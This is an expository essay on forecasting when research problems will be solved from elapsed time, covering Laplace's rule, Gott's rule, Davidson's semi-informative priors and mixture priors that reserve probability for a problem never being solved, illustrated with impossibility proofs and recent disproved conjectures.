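# Allowing for problems that may never be solved when forecasting from elapsed time

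## What does an elapsed-time forecast assume?

An elapsed-time forecast predicts when people will solve a problem from little more than how long the problem has been open. Forecasters use this method when nobody can tell how much work remains, as with an old conjecture in mathematics or a technology that no one yet knows how to build. The forecast is a probability distribution over solution dates, called an *elapsed-time prior*. *Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013) proposed one for when researchers will have a clear idea of how much work is left before artificial general intelligence (AGI). The common elapsed-time priors assume that somebody always succeeds eventually, which fits research problems badly.

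If people have worked on a problem for the whole 50 years it has been open, what is the chance that someone solves it in the next 10?

### Three answers

The oldest answer comes from Laplace's rule of succession. It assumes that each year of work is a trial with the same unknown chance p of success, and that before the first trial every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n trials without success, the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(n+2). After fifty years without a solution, the chance of one in the coming year is 1/52, a little under 2%. The chance of failure throughout the coming decade is the product of the yearly chances of failure, 51/52 × 52/53 × … × 60/61, which simplifies to 51/61. The chance of a solution within the decade is therefore 10/61, or 16.4%.

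Laplace's own example used a long string of successes rather than failures. Taking recorded history to be 5,000 years, he put the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1, and was widely ridiculed for it. Zabell (1989) points out in *The Rule of Succession* that people who quote this figure tend to leave out Laplace's next remark, that the number is far greater for anyone who understands why the sun rises. The rule is meant for someone who knows only the count of past successes and failures.

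A second rule uses only the problem's age and ignores the number of trials. If a problem has been open for a time T, it stays open for a further time t with probability T/(T+t). For a 50-year-old problem, the chance of staying open another ten years is 50/60, which leaves a 16.7% chance of a solution. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott (1993) argued for the rule in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, from the premise that there is nothing special about the moment when you look. If the present falls at a random point in the problem's total open life, the fraction of that life already gone is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The problem stays open for a further t if that fraction is below T/(T+t), which has probability T/(T+t). In a popular account, Gott says with 95% confidence that the future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the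 past. For the 50-year-old problem, that is about 15 months to 1,950 years, a range too wide to help much with planning a budget.

The same idea is called Lindy's law. Under this law, the life expectancy of things that do not perish, such as technologies, grows in proportion to their age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) uses that proportionality to derive a chance of survival that falls as a power of age. Gott's formula is the limiting case where the power is one.

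Gott's derivation is incomplete, and Caves (2000) rejects it outright in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*. It assumes that the observer arrives at a random point in the problem's life, which describes an observer who doesn't yet know the problem's age. Once you know that the age T is 50, the forecast depends on how long you already thought such problems last. Gott's formula does follow from a particular prior with no typical duration, in which the density of the total duration D is proportional to 1/D. A random moment in a life of length D falls at age T with density 1/D, so the product is proportional to 1/D², and the share of that lying beyond T+t is T/(T+t).

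Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, start from Laplace's rule and reach the same formula. They object that the answer Laplace's rule gives depends on what you count as a trial. If each decade is a trial, the 50-year-old problem has gone unsolved in five trials and has a 1/7 chance, or 14.3%, of being solved in the next decade. Counting years gives 16.4% for the same decade, and counting months gives 16.6%. As the trials get shorter, the chance approaches Gott's 16.7%.

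Both answers are probably too high for a hard problem. On the first day of work, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success within a year and 91% within ten, but ambitious research rarely succeeds that quickly. Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a long report on when AGI might arrive, keeps the rule's general form but replaces the 50%. The forecaster instead chooses the *first-trial probability*, the chance of success in the first year of work, by looking at comparable projects. A second input, the number of *virtual successes*, sets how fast the estimate falls with failure. Starting from 1/100, a hundred failures lower the estimate to 1/200 with one virtual success, the number Davidson mostly uses, but only to 1/110 with ten.

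With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/(b+1), the chance of success after n failures is 1/(b+n+1). Year j therefore fails with probability (b+j−1)/(b+j), and multiplying these probabilities for the first n years gives b/(b+n), the chance that the problem is still unsolved. Davidson's central first-trial probability for AGI is 1/300, so b is 299, and a problem unsolved after 50 years has a 10/359, or 2.8%, chance of being solved in the next 10. For notable mathematical conjectures, Davidson uses a figure of about 1/170 from the research group AI Impacts, which would raise that chance to 4.4%.

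The three rules share one formula. A problem open for T years stays open for t more with probability (b+T)/(b+T+t), where b is 0 for Gott, 1 for Laplace and 299 in Davidson's central case. You can think of b as the years of failure assumed before anyone started. It is also the median wait from the start, since at T = 0 the probability is b/(b+t), which is one half when t = b. Because b is added to T, the three forecasts differ widely after 50 years and would hardly differ after 50,000.

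### Survival and hazard

Two functions describe any forecast of this kind. The first is the *survival function* S(n), the probability that the problem is still open after n years of work. It is 1/(n+1) for Laplace and b/(b+n) for Davidson. Gott's rule is undefined at age zero because it scales the forecast by the problem's current age. From any later age T, the probability that the problem stays open for another t years is T/(T+t).

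The *hazard rate* is the chance that a problem still open at the start of a year is solved during that year. It is 1/(n+2) for Laplace, 1/(b+n+1) for Davidson and 1/(T+1) for Gott. S(n) is the product of (1 − hazard) over the first n years, so the hazard in the next year is 1 − S(n+1)/S(n). In all three rules the hazard falls with each year of failure, because failure is evidence that the problem is hard.

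For the 50-year-old problem, the chance of its still being open after a further stretch of work looks like this:

| Further years of work | Laplace | Gott | Davidson (first-trial probability 1/300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.6% | 83.3% | 97.2% |
| 100 | 33.8% | 33.3% | 77.7% |
| 1,000 | 4.9% | 4.8% | 25.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.51% | 0.50% | 3.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.03% |

### Where "never" drops out

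The columns start far apart, but they all go to zero because each entry is a fixed number divided by an ever larger one. The probability that nobody ever solves the problem is the limit of the survival function as time goes to infinity. Here that probability is exactly zero, even before the first year of work.

Statisticians usually treat the assumption that the event will eventually happen as harmless. In a summary of standard survival analysis, *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) lists starting at one and falling to zero among the properties of a survival function, which is right when the event is death.

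If people keep trying for ever, a research problem is certain to be solved eventually unless p, the unknown yearly chance of success, is exactly zero. Laplace's prior spreads its probability smoothly between 0 and 1, so it gives no probability to any single value. Davidson's prior strongly favours low values, but it is smooth too. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, it puts about 0.03% on p being less than one in a million, and nothing on p being zero.

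Zabell argues that this is not neutral, though it can look so. His argument concerns an old dispute about universal claims, such as the claim that the sun will rise every day for ever. After 5,000 years of sunrises, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 0.56 for another 4,000 years of them (5,000/9,000, which is Gott's formula again). But it gives the universal claim a chance of zero, however many sunrises there have been. The logician Augustus De Morgan accepted this result and held that no finite experience can support a claim about all time, a reply that Zabell calls "stonewalling". Zabell seems right that giving the universal claim no prior probability means being certain that it is false, and that no evidence can undo this certainty because a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero.

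The sunrise argument applies unchanged to another year without a solution. Anyone who applies Laplace's rule to a research problem assumes from the start that the problem is certain to be solved eventually. In 1919, Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch avoided this kind of assumption by placing lumps of probability on the end points of the interval. A mixture prior applies their remedy to forecasting by placing one lump on "never" and spreading the rest of the probability over finite solution times.

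### Why a small hazard is not enough

A constant hazard, however small, implies that the problem will eventually be solved, so it can't replace a separate probability that the problem is never solved. If the hazard is one in a million every year, the problem is still open after a thousand years with probability 99.9%, after a million with probability 37%, and after ten million with probability below 0.005%. For an impossible problem, the probability stays at 100%. *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* (2018) mentions an example of a nearly constant hazard, the naked mole rat, whose risk of death hardly changes with age but which still eventually dies.

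Even a hazard that falls towards zero may not leave a chance that the problem is never solved. That depends on the sum of the hazards over all future years. If the sum is infinite, survival goes to zero, and if it is finite (and no single year is certain to succeed), survival levels off above zero. Laplace's hazards of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to infinity, though very slowly. Their squares, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, have a finite sum, and survival levels off at exactly one half, even though a problem with those hazards could be solved in any given year.

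One of Davidson's variants shows how slow the fall can be. It defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent so far, instead of a calendar year. Once the number of researchers stops growing, each trial therefore takes longer than the last. If that number grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant, 41% of the probability lies beyond 1.2 million years of effort, which most people would call "never". Even this 41% eventually shrinks towards zero, because total effort keeps growing and so trials keep occurring. Davidson states that all these priors imply eventual success if research inputs keep increasing without limit, and sets aside a separate 10% or 20% for AGI being impossible.

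### The never-solved probability

The distinction may not matter much over ten years, when a forecaster can treat a one-in-a-million hazard and a proof of impossibility alike. It does matter when deciding whether to expect a solution at all, how long the average wait will be, or whether another century of funding makes sense. It also affects what a forecaster can learn from failure. Under the standard rules, a failed year can be evidence that the problem is harder than expected, but not that it has no solution.

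Assuming that something will eventually happen is harmless in many of the cases where people apply these rules, since buildings come down and firms close. But a research problem may never be solved, because the thing sought may not exist. Davidson's example is alchemy, for which a forecaster would want a much earlier starting date and a much higher initial weight on impossibility. Gott's rule alone, applied to alchemists who have failed for a thousand years, gives even odds of success within the next thousand. It would give the same odds for any other goal people had pursued for that long, whether or not it was possible.

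The *never-solved probability*, m, is the probability that nobody ever solves the problem as stated. It is m0 before any work begins and m_n after n years of failure. Physicists have turned minute amounts of lead into gold in particle accelerators, but this doesn't solve the alchemists' problem as stated, which was to do it with a furnace and chemicals. A disproof, or a proof that no method can work, *resolves* a problem without solving it, and so counts towards m.

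With the remaining probability, 1 − m, a solution arrives at some finite time. The three rules apply only to this *solvable case*. Their survival functions and hazard rates describe when a solution comes, given that one does. The probability that one comes is a separate input. A forecaster who uses the rules alone is assuming that m0 is zero, and m_n then stays at zero however long the failure lasts.

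## In what ways can a problem stay unsolved for ever?

The never-solved probability covers problems that stay unsolved for very different reasons. The task may be impossible, or the accepted axioms may be too weak to prove a statement or its opposite. A conjecture may be false, so nobody will ever prove it. People may also miss a solution that exists, give up, or stop needing the answer. A proof settles some of these cases, while others look just like slow progress.

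### Impossible tasks

Greek geometers wanted to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a compass and a straightedge and a finite number of steps. A circle of radius 1 has area π, so the square needs a side of length √π. The points where lines and circles cross are solutions of linear and quadratic equations, so starting from a length of 1, you can construct only lengths you can get from whole numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. All of these lengths are roots of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. In 1882 Ferdinand Lindemann proved that π is not a root of any such equation. If √π were one, π would be too, so you cannot square the circle with these tools.

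David Hilbert's tenth problem, from the list of 23 he presented in Paris in 1900, was to find an algorithm that determines whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. For example, 3x + 6y = 1 has no such solution, because the left side is always a multiple of 3. Hilbert did not ask for a proof that such an algorithm exists. According to *Undecidability in number theory* (2013), he was convinced that one did and that it only had to be found.

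In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that the algorithm Hilbert wanted does not exist, building on two decades of work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. Their method turns any computer program into an equation that has a whole-number solution exactly when the program eventually halts. Hilbert's algorithm could therefore be used to decide whether any given program halts, and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. *In Memory of Martin Davis* (2024) quotes Davis as counting hearing the news among the great pleasures of his life.

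### Statements that the axioms leave undecided

Georg Cantor showed in 1874 that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, even though both sets are infinite. His continuum hypothesis is that no set of real numbers has a size between those two. Cantor could not settle it, and neither could Hilbert, who put it first on his list of unsolved problems.

In work published between 1938 and 1940, Kurt Gödel constructed a model, a collection of sets that obeys all the standard axioms of set theory, in which the hypothesis holds. In 1963 Paul Cohen found a way to extend a model so that the axioms still hold but the hypothesis fails. Anything that follows from the axioms holds in every model of them. So there is no disproof of the hypothesis, because of Gödel's model, and no proof, because of Cohen's. (Both results assume that the axioms don't contradict each other.)

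Mathematicians still disagree about whether this ended the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis* describes a split between pluralists such as Cohen, who think the question has no answer, and non-pluralists such as Gödel, who think mathematics needs better axioms. Gödel proposed axioms asserting that certain very large infinite sets exist. Over the following 30 years these axioms settled many other independent statements, but Azriel Levy, Robert Solovay and others showed that the standard axioms of this kind cannot settle the continuum hypothesis. Hamkins (2011) argues in *The set-theoretic multiverse* that there are many universes of sets, and that mathematicians have already settled the hypothesis by learning in detail how it behaves across them.

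If the task is to prove or disprove the continuum hypothesis from the standard axioms, a forecaster can firmly set m to 1. If the task is to find out whether the hypothesis is true, m depends on which of these philosophers is right.

### False conjectures

Anyone trying to prove a false conjecture is also attempting the impossible, usually without suspecting it. In 2026 mathematicians learned that they had been doing this for about 80 years with two famous conjectures, and AI played a leading part in refuting both.

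The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, is about maps that move the points of a space according to polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks a small region around each point. If a second polynomial map can undo the first, the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. Keller conjectured the converse, that if the determinant is constant and nonzero, some polynomial map undoes the first. This is easy to see in one dimension, where the determinant is the slope and a polynomial with constant nonzero slope is a straight line.

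On 19 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 while, as Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reports, the football World Cup final was on. The map sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
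- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. But the map has no inverse, because it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), as *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) sets out. You can check the three points by hand in a few minutes. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map with proof-checking software within a day or so of the announcement. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, describes counterexamples in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional case is still open.

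The unit distance conjecture is about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid about 2n. In 1946 Paul Erdős found a rescaled grid in which the number of pairs grows slightly faster than any fixed multiple of n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any exponent above 1, however close to 1, the number of pairs is below n raised to that exponent once n is large enough. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved this with an infinite family of arrangements, and the mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that the exponent can be about 1.014.

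Erdős's question is harder to settle than his conjecture. The best upper limit proved so far is an exponent of 4/3, from 1984, and Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, points out that a gap remains between this limit and the new constructions. Between 2015 and 2021, Senger worked on lowering the limit but "got stuck".

### Solutions that nobody finds

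The disproof of the unit distance conjecture was within reach for decades, since it relies largely on number theory from the 1960s and later. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), Thomas Bloom writes that a human discoverer would have had to spend serious time trying to disprove something that Erdős firmly believed. They would also have had to think it worth extending Erdős's grid to more exotic number systems, and to know enough of a distant field to see that this would work. Timothy Gowers, who had thought about the problem a little, writes that "it never occurred to me to try to disprove it".

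If mathematicians had lost interest in 2020, the disproof might never have been found, and nobody would have known what they had missed. It is therefore hard to give a confirmed example of a solution that exists but is never found. Chess is a good candidate. An argument that goes back to Ernst Zermelo in 1913 shows that either one side can force a win from the opening position or both can force a draw. Working through every line of play would reveal which, but there are something like 10⁴⁴ legal positions. A computer that examined a billion billion of them per second would need about 3 × 10¹⁸ years, more than 200 million times the age of the universe. Somebody may find a shortcut, but nothing guarantees that one exists.

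### Work that stops

Other problems stay unsolved because people stop working on them. The United States started developing a nuclear-powered aircraft in 1946, and President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961, after 15 years and about a billion dollars. No aircraft had flown on nuclear power, though nobody had shown that it was impossible. By then, long-range missiles had taken over much of the planned bomber's role.

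An elapsed-time prior handles abandoned problems badly. In the survival function S(n), n is the number of years of work, so it stops growing when work stops. Another 50 years of effort might well have produced a nuclear aircraft, but that doesn't help a forecaster predict whether anyone will ever fly one. If nobody returns to a problem, it counts towards m however solvable it was. People do sometimes return, so abandonment is less final than a proof of impossibility.

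### Solved or only resolved

Impossible tasks, independent statements and false conjectures are usually resolved, because each leaves something definite to discover. Lindemann found a proof about π, Cohen a model and Alpöge a counterexample. After such a discovery people stop looking for the original solution, so the problem is no longer open even though it will never be solved.

In 1982 Erdős offered $300 for resolving the unit distance problem, and he later raised the prize to $500. Alon and colleagues note that either a proof or a disproof would have earned it. A bet that paid out only on a proof could never have paid out. When someone forecasts that a conjecture will "fall" by 2040, it's worth asking whether they mean that it will be proved or that it will be resolved either way.

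*Hilbert's Challenge* quotes Hilbert as saying that every mathematician shares his conviction that each definite problem must end in an answer or in a proof that no answer is possible, though he admits that nobody has proved this. His tenth problem did end with such a proof, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 makes the general claim doubtful. It shows that if a computer could generate a consistent list of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, those axioms leave some statements undecided.

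A statement that the axioms can't settle can stay open for ever if nobody shows that they can't settle it. One possible example is the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it were false, some even number would break it, and a finite check of that number would disprove the claim. So if the axioms can't settle the claim, it must be true. A proof that they can't settle it would therefore also prove the claim, and would need assumptions beyond those axioms. There may be no such assumptions that mathematicians would accept.

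### Competing outcomes

A forecast that allows for all this needs more than one curve. At any date a problem is solved, shown impossible, abandoned or still open, and the four probabilities add up to one:

P(solved) + P(shown impossible) + P(abandoned) + P(still open) = 1

Here "shown impossible" includes refuting a conjecture and proving a statement independent. As the years pass, probability moves from "still open" to the other three categories. The never-solved probability m is the share of the total probability that never reaches "solved".

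Suppose a forecaster doesn't know whether a problem has a solution. If the problem is still open at the start of a year, the forecaster gives it a 1% chance of being solved that year, a 0.5% chance of being shown impossible and a 0.5% chance of being abandoned for good. It then has a 98% chance of staying open each year, so the probability that it is still open after n years is 0.98ⁿ. Half of the remaining probability is that it has been solved, a quarter that it has been shown impossible and a quarter that it has been abandoned.

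| Years of work | Solved | Shown impossible | Abandoned | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 81.7% |
| 50 | 31.8% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 36.4% |
| 150 | 47.6% | 23.8% | 23.8% | 4.8% |
| No limit | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% |

In this example the problem is certain to close eventually, yet m is 50%. A forecaster who looked only at the 1% annual chance of a solution would get a 39.5% chance of a solution within 50 years (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) instead of 31.8%, and would expect the problem to be solved eventually with certainty. This forecaster wrongly treats a problem that closed in another way as if it could still be solved. Statisticians call these other endings *competing risks*.

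Real problems won't have constant chances like these, because the yearly chance of a solution should fall as failures accumulate. A problem may also have some chance of remaining in the "still open" state for ever, and that chance counts towards m too.

### The wording of the task

A small change in the wording of a task can change m from 1 to 0. The quadratic formula gives the roots of any equation of degree two from its coefficients, using arithmetic and a square root. In the sixteenth century, Italian mathematicians found similar formulas for degrees three and four, using cube roots as well. In 1824, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no such formula exists for the general equation of degree five, the *quintic*, even with roots of any order.

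Whether the quintic counts as unsolvable depends on what the solution is for. Anyone who just wants numerical values can still find them. For example, the left side of x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 is −1 at x = 1 and 29 at x = 2, so there is a root in between. Halving the interval thirty times, each time keeping the half where the sign changes, gives the root to within a billionth, at about 1.167303978. No formula using only whole numbers, arithmetic and nth roots gives this number exactly, but few people outside algebra would need one.

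The same goes for squaring the circle. In the fourth century BC Dinostratus did it using the quadratrix, a curve that a compass and straightedge cannot draw. A compass and straightedge are enough to construct an approximate square. If you take π to be 355/113, the side of the square for a circle of radius one kilometre is wrong by less than a tenth of a millimetre.

Some versions of Hilbert's tenth problem are easy. Gasarch (2021), in *Hilbert's Tenth Problem*, considers versions where the degree and the number of unknowns are fixed in advance. With one unknown, an algorithm is simple because any nonzero whole-number solution must divide the last nonzero coefficient, which leaves finitely many candidates to try. According to *Undecidability in number theory*, Hilbert's original wording was also weaker than the modern one, since he asked for an algorithm for a given equation. Under a literal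 reading, such an algorithm always exists. For any single equation, either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct, though nobody may know which. Matiyasevich's theorem rules out a single algorithm that works for all equations.

A forecaster therefore has to settle the problem's wording before choosing m, and an impossibility proof rules out a solution only for the wording it covers. The same applies to impossibility proofs about AI alignment. Often the people who wanted the problem solved would be happy with a version that the proof does not cover.

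### The Paris Academy stops reading

The Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris decided that squaring the circle was hopeless a century before anyone could prove it. On 3 May 1775 its members voted to stop receiving or examining any work on the problem. Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, reconstructs the decision from the Academy's manuscripts. The Academy also refused work on trisecting an angle and on perpetual motion. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that a compass and straightedge cannot trisect every angle, and the physics of energy later ruled out perpetual motion.

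La Frainaye, a valet of the Duke of Orléans, wrote the paper that prompted the vote. He put π at 256/81, or about 3.16, using his own definition of the square root of a quantity as one eighth of it. The Academy had received more than 300 papers on the subject since 1686, and some took considerable work to refute. In 1751 the academician François Nicole used tables calculated to sixteen figures to show that an author named Clerget was wrong in the eighth decimal place. Clerget published a reply accusing Nicole of cutting his decimals short.

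The Academy gave four reasons for its decision. James Gregory and Isaac Newton had argued that a more general version of the problem, for any sector of a circle, was impossible. Seventy years of experience had shown that refutations did not change the authors' minds. The other two reasons were a false rumour of a large government reward and the ruin that the obsession had brought to families. Jacob considers the last reason weak, having found only about ten authors out of some 150 who behaved unreasonably. Jacob thinks the real reason for the vote was that almost all scholars believed there was no solution, though the Academy took care not to use this as an argument.

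That belief dated back at least to 1701, when the Academy's memoirs remarked that geometers would long since have declared the problem impossible if they were content with strong likelihood instead of proof. The main mathematical result since then was Johann Heinrich Lambert's proof in 1768 that π is not a ratio of whole numbers. The proof drew little attention at the time, and it did not show that the problem was impossible, since √2 is not such a ratio either and is easy to construct.

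The 300 papers were weak evidence of impossibility, because people who redefine the square root would have failed at a solvable problem too. The failure of good geometers since antiquity was much better evidence. The decision looks like a sound way to save the academicians' time, and it prevented no solution, since none existed. But it may have delayed the proof of impossibility. Charles Hermite, who had proved for the number e what Lindemann later proved for π, declined to attempt π. Jacob wonders whether he was afraid of waking the old demon of circle squaring.

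## How does the chance of "never" grow with each year of failure?

A problem that is never solved follows a general law, "every year ends without a solution", much like "the sun rises every day". Laplace's rule gives such laws zero probability. Mathematicians and philosophers took about a century to work out how to give them a positive probability. Their method also determines how fast m, the probability that the problem is never solved, should grow with each year of failure.

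### General laws under Laplace's rule

*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) quotes an example that Augustus De Morgan gave in 1847. Suppose you have examined 100 of 1,100 things, and all 100 have a certain property. By Laplace's rule, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against the remaining 1,000 all having it too. De Morgan granted that this was "at variance with all our notions". He explained that we usually know more than the bare count, and he treated the rule's answers as minimum values that other knowledge could raise.

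In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad found the same difficulty without assuming an endless series of trials. Broad imagined an urn of N balls, each black or white, in which every number of black balls from 0 to N is equally likely. If the first n balls drawn are all black, the next is black with probability (n+1)/(n+2), which is Laplace's rule again, however many balls the urn holds. But the probability that all N are black is only (n+1)/(N+1). (Zabell points out that two Swiss mathematicians, Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier, had found this version of the rule in 1799.)

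Each ball stands for a year of work on a problem, and a black ball stands for a year in which people fail to solve it. If people will work on the problem for 1,000 years and have failed in the first 50, the chance that they fail in all 1,000 is 51/1,001, or 5.1%. If they will work on it for a million years, the chance that they never solve it is 0.005%.

Zabell traces the problem to the starting assumption. If all N+1 possible numbers of black balls are equally likely, "all black" has a probability of 1/(N+1) before anyone draws a ball. In the 1,000-year case that is one in 1,001. The 50 failures then make "all black" 51 times as likely, so they are strong evidence for the law even here, but the starting probability is so low that the result is still only about 5%.

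### A lump of probability on "never"

In 1922 the economist Francis Edgeworth wrote that "pure induction avails not without some finite initial probability" in favour of the law. Wrinch and Jeffreys had already included such a probability in 1919, with their lumps of probability at p = 0 and p = 1. For a research problem only the lump at p = 0 matters, since one failed year rules out p = 1.

Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, credit Wrinch and Jeffreys with the idea of a mixture prior, and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane with an important early use of it, in a paper read in Cambridge in December 1931. Haldane considered a primrose with 12 pairs of chromosomes. Two genes picked at random lie on different chromosomes with probability 11/12, and then exactly half of the offspring should show a new combination of the two traits.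 If the genes share a chromosome, that fraction can be anything from zero to a half. Haldane therefore gave a probability of 11/12 to a fraction of exactly one half and spread the other 1/12 over the values below it. If 160 of 400 seedlings show new combinations, the probability of exactly one half falls from 92% to 2.8%.

The probability of "never" grows with every failed year and drops to zero if somebody solves the problem, whereas Haldane's lump of probability could grow or shrink with each new seedling.

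Jeffreys built a general theory of statistical tests on this kind of prior. When an interviewer asked him in 1983 what his main contribution to statistics had been, he said it was "putting half the probability into a constant being 0" and spreading the other half over a range of values.

In the 1931 paper Haldane also derived a replacement for Laplace's rule. Wagenmakers and colleagues set it out for any general law, and for the law "this problem fails every year" it takes three steps:

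1. Give the law a probability of 1/2 at the start. If it is true, n years of failure are certain. If it is false and p follows Laplace's prior, they have probability 1/(n+1). So n failures favour the law by n+1 to 1.
2. Since the law started at even odds, its probability is now (n+1)/(n+2), which leaves 1/(n+2) for its being false.
3. Somebody can solve the problem next year only if the law is false. In that case Laplace's rule gives a 1/(n+2) chance of success. The overall chance is the product, 1/(n+2)².

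Under Haldane's rule, the yearly chances of a solution are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. After 50 failed years, the chance of a solution in the coming year is 1/2,704, compared with 1/52 under Laplace's rule. As shown earlier, this series gives a problem a one-half chance of never being solved, which is the lump of probability on "never".

If the starting probability of "never" is some other value m0, the chance of a solution next year, after n years of failure, is (1 − m0)/((n+2)(n·m0+1)). Haldane printed the numerator as 1 instead of 1 − m0, an error that Wagenmakers and colleagues correct. If m0 is 1, the chance of a solution should be zero, but Haldane's version gives a positive number.

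Haldane thought the smaller chance of an exception "a more reasonable estimate", but in some cases it is far too small. Wagenmakers and colleagues give the example of the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which computers have checked up to 4 × 10¹⁸. By Haldane's reasoning, the chance that any exception exists is about one in 2 × 10¹⁸. Number theorists have good reason to be less sure, because patterns can fail beyond the numbers checked. A standard formula for estimating how many primes lie below a given number comes out too high everywhere anyone has checked, yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it comes out too low infinitely often. Small numbers aren't a random sample of all numbers, and the same problem applies to predicting future years of research from past ones.

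### The other Haldane prior

Statisticians usually use "Haldane's prior" to mean a different proposal from the same paper. It gives p a density proportional to 1/(p(1−p)), which rises so steeply as p approaches 0 or 1 that the total probability is infinite, making the prior *improper*. According to Etz and Wagenmakers, Jeffreys published it eight months before Haldane.

Davidson notes that this prior gives the naive estimate of a chance, successes divided by trials. After a single failed year, it puts the chance of ever succeeding at zero. This is the opposite of Laplace's error, and a forecaster can't moderate it because the prior lacks the adjustable weight on "never" that a mixture prior has, m0.

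The physicist E. T. Jaynes used the improper prior to show what Laplace's rule assumes. If you start from the density 1/(p(1−p)) and see one success and one failure, you multiply the density by p for the success and by 1−p for the failure, and the result is flat. So Laplace's flat prior suits someone who has already seen the event happen once and fail to happen once, and so knows that both are possible. With an open research problem, nobody has seen a success, and the main doubt may be whether one is possible.

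Richard Price came close to this in the 1760s, in an appendix to Thomas Bayes's essay on probability. He held that the first time we see an event, we learn only that it can happen, and that we start calculating how often to expect it after that.

### The updating formula

Haldane's steps work for any starting probability m0 and for any survival function S(n), the chance of n failures in the solvable case.

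- Before work begins, the chance that nobody ever solves the problem is m0. In that case n years of failure are certain, so "never solved, and n failures so far" has probability m0 × 1.
- The chance that somebody eventually solves it is 1 − m0. In that case n years of failure have probability S(n), so "solved later, and n failures so far" has probability (1 − m0) × S(n).
- These are the only two ways to see n failures, so together they give the total probability of n failures, m0 + (1 − m0)S(n).

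Once the n failures have happened, m_n is the part of this total that comes from "never":

m_n = m0 / (m0 + (1 − m0) S(n))

The formula is easier to use with odds. The odds of "never" start at m0 to 1 − m0, and n failures multiply them by 1/S(n).

For the 50-year-old problem, an m0 of 10% means starting odds of 1 to 9. Under Laplace's rule, S(50) is 1/51, so the odds become 51 to 9 and m rises to 85%. With Davidson's first-trial probability of 1/300, S(50) is 299/349, so the odds grow by only a sixth and m rises to 11.5%.

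The chance of a solution in the next ten years is the forecast for the solvable case multiplied by 1 − m_n. Under Laplace's rule that is 16.4% × 15%, or 2.5%. With Davidson's prior it is 2.8% × 88.5%, which is also 2.5%. Without the lump, the first forecast was six times the second. The forecaster using Laplace's rule thinks the problem is probably unsolvable but would be solved fairly soon if it were solvable, while the one using Davidson's prior thinks it is probably solvable but will take a long time. Their agreement is a coincidence, and after 200 years of failure their forecasts would be 0.2% and 1.7%.

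In all the rules with the form S(n) = b/(b+n), the multiplier 1/S(n) equals 1 + n/b. The odds on "never" therefore grow in a straight line: they double after b years of failure and triple after 2b. Here b is 1 for Laplace, 99 for a first-trial probability of 1/100 and 299 for 1/300. The years of failure needed before m reaches 50% vary enormously:

| Starting probability m0 | Laplace's rule | First-trial probability 1/100 | First-trial probability 1/300 |
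|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 years | 9,702 years | 29,302 years |
| 10% | 8 years | 792 years | 2,392 years |
| 20% | 3 years | 297 years | 897 years |

Growth is this slow in the right-hand columns because a failed year may mean either that the problem has no solution or that the solution is harder to find than the forecaster supposed. If the hazard rate falls with each failure, the forecaster attributes much of the failure to the second explanation. A constant hazard rate rules that explanation out, because it assumes the forecaster knows exactly how hard the problem would be if it were solvable. Suppose m0 is 10% and the first year's chance of success is 1%. After 1,000 failed years, m is 55% if the hazard falls as in Davidson's prior and 99.96% if it stays at 1%.

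Before the outcome is known, a forecaster has no reason to expect m to rise on average. If m0 is 10%, Laplace's rule gives a 45% chance of a solution in the first year, which would take m to zero, and a 55% chance of failure, which would take it to 18.2%. The average of these outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is 10%, the same as m0.

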